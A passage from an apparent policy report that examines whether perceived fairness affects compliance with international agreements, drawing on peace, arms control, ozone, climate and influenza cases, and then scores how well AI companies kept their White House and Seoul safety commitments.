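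Druckman and Albin compared these scores with an existing three-point rating of whether the parties had carried out each agreement. They also used a measure of how difficult each conflict was, based on conditions such as hostile neighbours, more than 50,000 soldiers, and groups likely to sabotage the peace. Difficulty correlated most strongly with implementation, at −0.65. The total fairness score correlated with implementation at 0.56, but after adjusting for difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.46 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

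These figures depend on two decisions about cases. Druckman and Albin left out Rwanda's 1993 agreement, which had one of the highest fairness scores and failed. They argued that the president had signed under pressure and that the agreement's principles were meaningless in practice. They also lowered El Salvador's rating from success to partial success because promised economic and social reforms had not happened. Both decisions are defensible, but they were made with the outcomes known, and both strengthened the result. With Rwanda included and El Salvador's original rating restored, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.40. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eight.

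The result for equality is much sturdier:

| Principle | Average importance in the agreements (0 to 2) | Correlation with implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.27 | 0.76 |
| Compensation | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Need | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Proportionality | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The correlation for equality stays at 0.73 after both changes are reversed. *Equality Matters* (Albin and Druckman, 2012) also found that agreements based on equality lasted longer, whether or not the parties were equally powerful, while the other principles made no such difference.

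The sixteen agreements do not show that equal duties would work better than differentiated ones in an AI agreement. Proportionality, the principle closest to differentiated obligations, was absent from most of them, so its effects were hard to observe. The parties were also former enemies who had to share one country, and giving two armed groups equal political rights is different from imposing equal testing costs on the United States and Barbados.

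### Fair terms or good relations

Druckman and Wagner (2019), in *Justice matters*, studied fifty peace agreements from 1957 to 2008. They used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step in a proposed causal chain is connected to the next. The results fit a chain in which a fair process led to fair terms, fair terms to a stable agreement, and a stable agreement to lasting peace. Fairness was more strongly connected with lasting peace than various other features of the conflicts were.

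The events happen in roughly that order, which makes the chain plausible, but good relations between the parties could produce every step. Suppose that ten pairs of parties are friendly and ten are hostile. Eight of the friendly pairs and two of the hostile pairs write fair agreements, and the rest write unfair ones. Each friendly pair has an 80% chance of keeping the peace and each hostile pair a 20% chance, whatever the terms. On average, 68% of the fair agreements would last, compared with 32% of the unfair ones, even though fairness had no effect.

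Sierra Leone's failed 1996 agreement shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a fair process from those of trust between the parties. Druckman and Wagner (2016) report that the government and the rebels exchanged many messages through intermediaries, public statements and the battlefield, and did not follow principles of fair play and openness. The unfair process may have caused the agreement to fail, or the two sides may have trusted each other too little for either a fair process or a lasting peace. A better test would use cases in which mediators followed the same procedure with friendly and hostile parties, so that the fairness of the process did not depend on how well the parties got on.

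### Fair procedures in trade, arms control and environmental talks

Studies of other negotiations look at how well the talks went. *Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) examined 22 trade negotiations, some bilateral and some multilateral. Fair procedures correlated very strongly with effective agreements in both groups, while fair distribution was connected with effectiveness only when the procedures were also fair. This fits developing countries' complaint about the "Green Room" meetings in Seattle, although the correlation could also mean that fair procedures are easier to follow when a deal is already close.

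The pattern varies by subject. *Bargaining over Weapons* compared ten two-party and ten multi-party arms control negotiations and found a strong effect of fair procedures only in the two-party talks. Most of that effect came from about half of the ten cases. In environmental negotiations, the result was nearly the reverse. Fair procedures correlated with effectiveness at about 0.8 in ten large negotiations, and fair representation mattered most. In ten small ones, the relationship was negative after adjusting for distributive fairness.

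| Subject | Number of negotiations | Two or a few parties | Many parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 22 | Fair procedures helped | Fair procedures helped |
| Arms control | 20 | Helped, mainly in half the cases | No clear effect |
| Environment | 20 | Hindered, after adjustment | Helped strongly |

If a global AI framework is like an environmental treaty, giving Barbados a say should therefore help governments reach a good agreement, but the evidence gives no clear reason to expect this if the framework is more like arms control. Chance may explain part of the difference between the findings, because with only ten cases a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

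"Effective" also has a narrow meaning in this work. The environmental study measured effectiveness by how many issues the negotiators resolved, how long they took, how many parties supported the result, how comprehensive it was, and whether it benefited the parties jointly. A treaty could score well on all five and still have members that broke it. Only the research on peace agreements followed what the parties did afterwards, so the other studies are evidence about reaching agreements.

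### Who judged the fairness

In nearly all of these studies, outsiders judged whether an agreement was fair. Druckman and Albin chose principles that coders could find in a text without knowing what the parties thought, partly because the negotiators were no longer available for interviews. This made the scores more consistent, but the scores do not measure perceived fairness. Rwanda's president signed his country's agreement only as the least damaging option in the short run, yet it scored 4 out of 8, well above the average of 2.9.

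Knowing the outcome of a negotiation can also influence how coders score it. The coders of the environmental negotiations rated both fairness and effectiveness, relying mostly on books and articles written after the talks. They did not know the hypotheses, but historians may describe a successful negotiation as more open and respectful than an identical one that failed. The peace study had less of this problem because its coders scored the text of each agreement, while other researchers had rated its implementation.

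Helmut Breitmeier's *The Legitimacy of International Regimes* (2008), which examined legitimacy and compliance using the International Regimes Database, also has the problem of outside judgement. Specialists coded the database's 23 environmental regimes, which are sets of rules and institutions for managing a shared problem. These specialists may know far more about a regime than an ordinary coder, but they can consider a rule legitimate when a government bound by it does not.

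Experiments can record the parties' own views. Druckman and Wagner cite one in which participants played lawyers for homeowners and building contractors, and those who thought the process was fair reached better agreements. To study real governments, researchers would need to ask negotiators what they thought when they signed and then wait to see who complied. The AI declarations would be a good subject because many of the officials who negotiated them are still in office or easy to find.

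### Voluntary climate pledges

Most of the agreements in these studies were binding treaties or settlements between armed groups. The studies include almost no voluntary security promises between states, and nothing like the company pledges made at Seoul. Scores for G7 and G20 promises cover non-binding commitments, but they measure compliance, not fairness. The Paris Agreement provides another large set of comparable promises because each country sets its own emissions target.

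David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked more than 800 climate policy experts how ambitious and credible these pledges were. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022) reports that the experts tended to rate more ambitious pledges as more credible, even though demanding promises are harder to keep. They rated Europe highly on both. The experts' ratings were closely related to the quality of a country's political institutions. This suggests that governments able to carry out difficult policies also promise more, which is another selection effect.

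For AI, the finding is a reason to consider whether a government has competent regulators and stable policies before considering how fair it thinks the terms are. But the survey measured experts' expectations, and experts can share the same mistaken view of a country. They rated the American pledge as one of the less credible, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement for a second time. This is only weak evidence of their judgement, because the first withdrawal was already an obvious reason to doubt the pledge.

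Researchers cannot yet fully compare pledges with results because most targets are for 2030. Even then, a country could meet its target because of a recession or cheaper solar panels rather than its pledge.

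## Case histories from arms control, ozone, climate and influenza

Case histories can follow one government from its complaint to what it did next, which statistical studies rarely do because they average over many agreements. In each of the five cases here, an agreement or network gave some countries better terms than others, and at least one government called this unfair. Japan and Canada left, India never joined, and Indonesia stopped cooperating for a while, but many other governments made similar complaints and kept their promises.

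### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had started from the fleets' existing strength, so the treaty worked much like a freeze and preserved the American and British lead.

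Japan's navy had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at the 70% ratio and 67% stronger at 60%. Japan settled for 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications to most of their bases in the western Pacific. The bargaining was lopsided because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew how far Tokyo would go. The Japanese public learned of this in 1931, when one of the codebreakers published a memoir.

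Some officers objected on principle to an inferior ratio. Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at the conference, thought a sovereign state was entitled to parity. Other slights strengthened this view. The Paris peace conference had rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, and the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. But Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, defended the ratio. The navy was taking about a third of the government's budget, and in an open race the United States could have outbuilt Japan by much more than five to three.

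In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was withdrawing from the Washington Naval Treaty. At talks in London it demanded a "common upper limit", the same kind of equal cap that party A disliked in the earlier compute example. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

The ratio for capital ships had not changed since 1922, so resentment of it can't easily explain why Japan left when it did. Japan's foreign policy, however, had changed a great deal. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 the government announced that it would leave the League of Nations, which had refused to recognise the conquest. Expecting a conflict with the United States over China would have given Japan a practical reason to want a bigger fleet. The ratio was also about to put Japan at a greater disadvantage, because in March 1934 Congress authorised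 the US navy to build all the ships the treaties allowed, which it had never done.

Resentment of the unequal ratio probably still contributed to Japan's withdrawal. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in 1930, after he accepted a second treaty that extended the limits to smaller warships, and a later navy minister forced out many of the officers who supported limits. The ratio gave opponents of the treaties an argument the public could understand. However, a ratio of 70% probably would not have kept Japan in the treaty, because by 1934 its government was asking for parity.

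A freeze on compute would resemble the battleship limits fairly closely, because the leaders would keep their lead in an expensive technology with military uses and a rival would have to accept a lower rank. China would start from a worse position than Japan did, since a freeze at the shares Epoch AI estimated for May 2025 would set the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about 5:1. Verification would also be harder than it was for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch. Even so, Japanese designers secretly began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the permitted size, shortly before their government gave notice of withdrawal. An AI developer could use a notice period in the same way.

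### Five states that may keep nuclear weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty gives these members a right to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The exchange is uneven because non-nuclear states must comply immediately and open their facilities to inspectors, while the promise to disarm has no deadline.

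India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, called the result discriminatory and refused to sign. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. After the 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, described the system as "nuclear apartheid". But India also had good reason to want a deterrent. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, China tested its first bomb two years later, and India had tried without success to get security guarantees from the nuclear powers. A treaty that made China disarm would have addressed both India's complaint about inequality and its fear of China, so we can't tell from its refusal which mattered more.

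India's later conduct suggests some self-serving bias. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from a rule against supplying states outside the NPT. This gave India much of the treaty's civil benefit without requiring it to give up its weapons. Indian officials welcomed the exemption, although no other state outside the treaty had the same one.

For half a century, the treaty's members have openly complained about it and mostly complied with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has formally found six of them, about 3% of the non-nuclear members, in breach of their inspection duties: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Most of the others never had a weapons programme. Allies such as Germany and Japan rely on American protection, and American pressure stopped weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.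 Their compliance therefore does not show that they consider the terms acceptable. When non-nuclear states lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament, most of them wrote another treaty, the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. More than seventy states have joined it, but none of the nuclear powers has signed.

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The latest conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The main obstacle in May 2026 was one sentence about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted the document say Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks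 on its inspected nuclear sites.

Non-nuclear states had a separate complaint. The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but Flatoff and Kimball write that they worked together "to methodically eliminate" specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final revision omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said that many non-nuclear states had been flexible and that it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear ones.

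These complaints do not seem to have caused the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the primary cause, though it adds that another dispute might have had the same effect. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a decision on how to run future reviews. The procedure does not seem to have been at fault either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said all members had found the process transparent and inclusive. She had an interest in saying so, but if she was right, a fair process was not enough to produce agreement.

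No member left the treaty over the failed conference, and its obligations remain in force. The longer-term danger is that members stop believing in the bargain. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) judges that members still support the treaty in words but that their follow-through has been weak. Nakamitsu warned the five nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other members would keep their side of the bargain if the five neglected disarmament.

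An AI agreement that licensed only today's leading developers would copy the NPT's division between those who have a technology and those who promise not to build it. The NPT's offer of civil technology would be harder to copy, because a power station can use uranium far below weapons grade, whereas the same AI model may be useful to a hospital and dangerous in other hands. Countries without frontier AI would also be giving up more than non-nuclear states did, since most governments have never wanted nuclear weapons but many want a competitive AI industry.

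### Delay and money for the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had produced and used most of them. In the mid-1980s Americans used about a kilogram of CFCs per person each year, and Indians used roughly a hundredth as much. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet each deadline, but China and India still stayed out. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that the West had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. Henry Shue defended the same standard of responsibility.

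Governments responded to this complaint in London in 1990 by agreeing to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. The American government at first opposed the fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. The initial budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

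The fund also gives recipients a say. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. Payments can depend on results. In 1999 the committee promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages, and released the money in yearly instalments after checking each reduction. China shut its last ordinary CFC production in 2007, more than two years early.

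The overall record is exceptionally good:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Membership | Every UN member state |
| Last date for ending most CFC use | 1996 in developed countries, 2010 in developing ones |
| Fall in use of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals | About 99% |
| Money approved by the fund since 1991 | More than $4 billion |
| Fund budget for 2024 to 2026 | $965 million |
| Annual reporting | About half of members reported fully at first; nearly all do now |

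Later deadlines and money very likely brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol, because both governments had asked for help and joined soon after getting it. The effect of perceived fairness on compliance is harder to judge, because countries also had economic reasons to join. Chemical companies developed affordable substitutes, and the protocol restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, so staying out would have become expensive anyway.

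The Montreal Protocol classed Russia as a developed country, so it got neither the ten-year delay nor the access to the fund that developing countries received. After the Soviet economy collapsed, Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Foreign donors then paid to close its CFC factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. This fits the theory of Chayes and Chayes that many governments break promises because they lack the means to keep them. Money for new factories may make a poor country happier with the terms, but it also makes the country able to comply, and the ozone case can't separate the two effects.

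Payment did not prevent all cheating. Between about 2013 and 2017, someone in eastern China emitted roughly 7,000 tonnes a year of a banned CFC, years after the government had accepted money to end production. Scientists traced the emissions with air monitors in South Korea and Japan, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. An AI agreement would have no comparable way to detect a secret training run from another country.

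In 2016 the parties again gave developing countries more time, this time to limit hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Developed countries began cutting in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan and several oil producers have until 2028. An AI agreement could use a similar schedule for reporting duties or for creating testing institutes. A grace period for dangerous models would be much riskier, for the same reason that exempting poorer countries from safety tests would be risky.

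The Multilateral Fund's spending is also a poor guide to what compensation would cost for AI. Countries that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators that worked just as well, but a country that gave up frontier AI would have no close substitute. A single large AI data centre can cost several times what the fund has spent in total. A similar fund could pay for inspectors and evaluators in poorer countries, but it could not realistically compensate a government for giving up the chance to compete in frontier AI.

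### Climate targets that only some countries had

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in a strict form. It required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. They had contributed much less to past emissions and were much poorer.

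American politicians rejected this division before the negotiations had finished. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty that bound developed countries unless it also set commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution separately opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing both the exemption of China and India and the cost. A government that expects a treaty to be expensive has an incentive to call it unfair as well. Even if China had accepted a target, the Senate could still have refused because of the cost.

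Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, committing to cut emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but by 2009 they were about 17% above. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw and complained that Kyoto did not cover the United States and China, the two largest emitters. He also said that compliance would require buying about C$14 billion of emissions credits. Canada left before the final accounting and so avoided Kyoto's penalty for missing a target, which deducted 1.3 tonnes from a country's next allowance for every tonne of excess. China was already exempt when Canada ratified, so the cost of the credits explains the timing of the withdrawal better than the unfairness does.

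The exemption also looked less reasonable as time passed. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, but its 1992 classification did not change. Nearly every government joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which dealt with this problem by asking every country to set its own target, while developed countries kept a duty to provide finance.

Letting countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement did not end complaints from the United States. When President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, he called the agreement "very unfair" and said it let China increase its emissions for years. The previous American administration had chosen the American target. Trump also opposed most climate regulation at home, so a different division of the burden might not have satisfied him. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

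The COP31 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ended without their main political agreement. Developing countries had made familiar claims about fairness. Raman (2026), in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*, reports that the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, appealed to differentiated responsibilities and insisted that developed countries had a legal duty to pay. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that they criticized slow progress on finance and indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to the effects of climate change.

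Yet the governments that rejected the final text mostly did so because it asked too little. Gulf News' *COP31 climate talks end without major deal* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries objected that the draft did not mention fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia had opposed a commitment to phase them out. The Marshall Islands, threatened by rising seas, told delegates that accepting the text would betray its people, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Pact* (2026). Pakistan, by contrast, urged delegates not to sacrifice the whole package over the parts some countries disliked.

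Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, go further and say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. They blame the European Union, and they write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. Their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources, but the news reports agree that the European Union and its allies rejected the text. If Chatterjee and Kung are right about the developing countries, many of the governments with the best-known grievance about burden-sharing were prepared to accept the pact despite that grievance.

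They also report that by the evening of 21 November, several groups of developing countries had not been consulted for two days, and that delegates wondered whether the organisers were speaking only to rich countries. This complaint resembles those about closed meetings at Seattle in 1999, although it does not appear to have decided the outcome in Antalya.

The failure was limited. Governments still adopted many separate decisions, and their commitments from earlier conferences remain in place. About eighty countries also signed a pledge outside the formal talks to get 35% of their final energy use from electricity by 2035. No government announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement because of the collapse.

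Climate politics resembles AI politics in that a few countries create most of the risk, all countries could suffer from it, and private companies carry out most of the activity involved. A Seoul-style promise, in which each company chooses its own threshold, is close to a Paris pledge. Kyoto's permanent lists are a warning for AI, because an agreement that graded duties by today's compute could be out of date within a few years. COP31 illustrates the risk of requiring consensus, since a small group can block an agreement for being too weak as easily as for being too strong.

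### Indonesia's influenza samples

Of the five cases, only influenza began with purely voluntary cooperation. For about half a century, countries had sent flu samples to laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Scientists used the samples to track the virus and choose vaccine strains. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, explains that no treaty created this network, so no member had legally committed to share anything.

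Indonesia suffered more human cases of the H5N1 bird flu than any other country, with 116 by the end of 2007 and a death rate above 80%. Around the start of that year, Indonesia stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the country's consent. Irwin's *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, called it unfair that companies would use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesia was unlikely to get. Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007) quotes an Indonesian official complaining of an "unfair mechanism".

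Indonesia's complaint combined several standards of fairness. The country bore much of the burden of the disease and supplied valuable virus samples, but richer countries would get most of the benefit. Indonesia also objected to the procedure. Irwin notes that no document clearly explained what each laboratory could do with a sample, and the WHO admitted that people had sought patents on modified viruses without the supplying countries' consent. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) bases Indonesia's case on sovereignty over biological material, transparency and equity, and reports that most developing countries supported this position.

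Critics replied that a virus is not a resource a country should bargain over. Fidler pointed out that the biodiversity convention, which Indonesia cited, aimed to protect resources that communities had cultivated and conserved. Nobody wanted to conserve H5N1, and withholding samples endangered people everywhere, including Indonesians. The American delegation argued that international health rules that took effect in June 2007 required countries to share samples without preconditions. Those rules mention "public health information" but do not expressly mention samples, so Indonesia could plausibly deny that it had broken a promise.

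Indonesia's refusal was also a bargaining tactic, and it won concessions. In March 2007, after the WHO promised to help expand vaccine production and revise the laboratories' rules, the government said it would resume sharing. The network received three samples. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* records another partial resumption that September, but Indonesia sent no samples in 2009. Throughout the dispute, it asked for a standard contract specifying how recipients could use each sample. It was willing to share when it had more control over the terms, and in 2008 it agreed to publish genetic sequences through a new database whose users had to consult the scientists who supplied the data.

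Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* adds that as governments came to see bird flu as a security threat, many rushed to stockpile scarce medicines and vaccines, which made the inequality more obvious and Indonesia's samples more valuable. A dislike of unfair treatment and an opportunity to bargain therefore arose together, and each would have encouraged the same behaviour.

In 2011, after four years of talks, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that use the network pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year. Vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts with the WHO and choose from a list of benefits to provide, such as donating at least a tenth of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. Laboratories inside the network should not seek patents on the samples, but manufacturers may patent their own products. In *One world, one health*, the epidemiologist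 Peter Horby says Indonesia's objection helped because it made people think about sharing benefits fairly. His colleague Malik Peiris calls the framework a start, since it covers only influenza.

Governments have struggled to extend the bargain to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries can't bring it into force until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. They missed the original deadline and extended it by a year, to May 2027 (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). On 13 November 2026, they repeated their commitment to meet that date (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

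The dispute is mainly about when companies must commit themselves:

- The Africa Group wants countries or regions to keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access.
- The European Union wants to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. It fears that strict contracts at the research stage would slow down science and burden small companies.

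Both plans include binding contracts, so the two sides are closer than they sound in their speeches. More than eighty countries have already proposed standard wording. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, now speaking for an alliance of mostly developing countries, answered that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports Algeria's warning, on behalf of the African countries, that suppliers of samples will not trust a system that guarantees access but provides benefits only when convenient.

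James Love, who directs a group that campaigns on access to medicines, doubts that samples provide much leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he argues that a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and that tracing who used which sequence may be impractical. He would enforce benefit-sharing when a company applies to sell its product, because governments control that step. Pakistan has replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from getting it quickly and lawfully under agreed terms.

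The same choice could arise over AI incidents. A country that reported a dangerous failure of a foreign model would help the developer and everyone else, and it might reasonably ask for early access to the fix. But it would have little leverage if the same failure had also happened elsewhere. Most countries could bargain more effectively over access to their markets, as Macron has suggested. The influenza case also shows how easily voluntary cooperation can stop. Indonesia could stop sharing without notice or penalty, and for some time it could alternate between sharing and refusing.

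### Exit, complaint and settlement

| Case | Main complaint | What the complainants did | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Japan had a lower rank | Japan left with notice | Expansion in China |
| NPT | Five states keep their weapons | India stayed out; most others complained and complied | Security threats and alliances |
| Ozone | Poor countries had to help repair rich countries' damage | China and India joined after getting money and time | Substitutes and trade limits |
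| Kyoto | Only developed countries had targets | The US never ratified; Canada left | Cost of compliance |
| Influenza | Suppliers of samples might get no vaccine | Indonesia withheld samples, then bargained | A chance to gain leverage |

Governments that faced the same terms often made the same complaint but acted differently. Canada and Japan both had Kyoto targets of 6% below 1990 levels, and both objected that the largest emitters had no obligations. Canada withdrew. Japan stayed until the end of the period and met its target, partly by counting forests and buying credits, then refused to take on another. Japan had a much smaller gap to close than Canada.

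Brazil, Argentina and India all called the NPT discriminatory for decades. India stayed out, but Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, even though the five nuclear powers had kept all their privileges. By then, Argentina and Brazil had replaced their military governments and agreed to inspect each other's facilities, while India still had nuclear-armed rivals. France disliked the ratios in the 1922 Washington naval treaty at least as much as Japan did, because the treaty treated France as Italy's equal. France refused the main limits in the 1930 treaty but was not the first to withdraw from the 1922 one.

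In these comparisons, a sense of unfairness was not enough to make a government leave. Governments that left or stayed out also had a military or financial reason. The grievance was therefore a contributing cause at most, though it may have made exit easier to defend at home.

Payment and delay worked best when the complaint was about cost. The Multilateral Fund could calculate the price of refitting a factory and pay it. This was harder under the influenza framework, because vaccines are scarce in a pandemic and companies can't deliver them until they have been made. Nobody found a sum of money that would make up for Japan's lower rank or India's exclusion from the recognised nuclear powers. Japan did accept the ratio for more than a decade in return for a promise not to fortify Pacific bases, so a different kind of concession can win acceptance for a time. Similarly, a fund might satisfy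 a country that finds AI testing too expensive, but not one that, like India, wants to be a producer.

### What five chosen cases cannot prove

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous partly for the complaints they provoked. Suppose that 40 of 100 agreements provoked serious complaints of unfairness, and that 10 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60 lost a member. The exit rate would be 25% in both groups, so unfairness would have made no difference, but a historian could still write ten convincing accounts of aggrieved governments that left. All five cases here involved complaints, so they can't show how often unfair terms lead to exit.

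The cases also influenced one another. American officials resisted the ozone fund because they were thinking ahead to climate change, and *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* links the influenza framework to Indonesia's earlier outbreak and counts the framework among the precedents for the pandemic annex. India criticized unequal terms in three of the five cases. The cases are therefore not independent tests of the same idea, and success with a complaint in one forum may encourage a government to try again in another.

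Historians also have to infer motives from speeches and archives. Japan's government had no reason to say it was leaving a treaty to prepare for conquest when it could cite equality instead. Canada's minister gave both fairness and cost as reasons, and no record can show how much each mattered. Comparing governments under the same terms helps, but Canada and Japan, or India and Brazil, differed in many ways besides the one that seems most important.

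The naval, nuclear, ozone and Kyoto agreements were binding treaties with formal rules for leaving. Most AI commitments have no such rules. The influenza network had none either. The WHO could tell that Indonesia had stopped cooperating only because it knew which samples to expect. An AI company that stopped sharing test results might be harder to notice, since outsiders often don't know which tests it has run.

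## How far AI commitments have been kept

Researchers have scored several sets of AI promises, mostly from what companies and governments publish about themselves. Companies could show that they had kept about half of one major set. Governments scored close to 100% on theirs, but their promises were easier and the researchers scoring them accepted weaker evidence.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

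In July 2023 seven American companies made eight promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, giving a point only if the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

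The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. Some promises did much better than others:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and passed largely by default; the other eight averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
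| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps them promote those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government.

The scores may understate compliance, because the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight headings, and describing their defences in detail could help thieves. The scores may also overstate compliance where a promise was vague. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

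The seven original signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that suited the promises, which would be a selection effect. The first seven may also have had more influence over the wording, which on Franck's theory would make them more willing to comply. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

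Capacity could matter as well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The six include the largest developers, and the forum publishes guidance on how to meet such commitments. Only two of the sixteen companies were based outside the United States: Cohere in Canada and Stability AI in Britain. They averaged 40%, about the same as the American companies outside the forum, so these scores provide no evidence that a company's home country made a difference.

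The White House asked every company to make the same promises, including some that largely did not build models and so had few weights to protect. Some companies may have scored zero on weight security because the promise didn't fit them. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring promises to each type of company, a practical argument for differentiated obligations. They did not ask the companies whether they considered the identical promises unfair.

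### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due in February 2025. Soon after that deadline, six of the sixteen original signers had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency.

Four more companies have joined since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework by December 2025. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* still counted twelve in early 2026. Ten of the twelve were original signers, the same number that the tracker had rated as fully or partly compliant, so the record seems to have improved little after the deadline.

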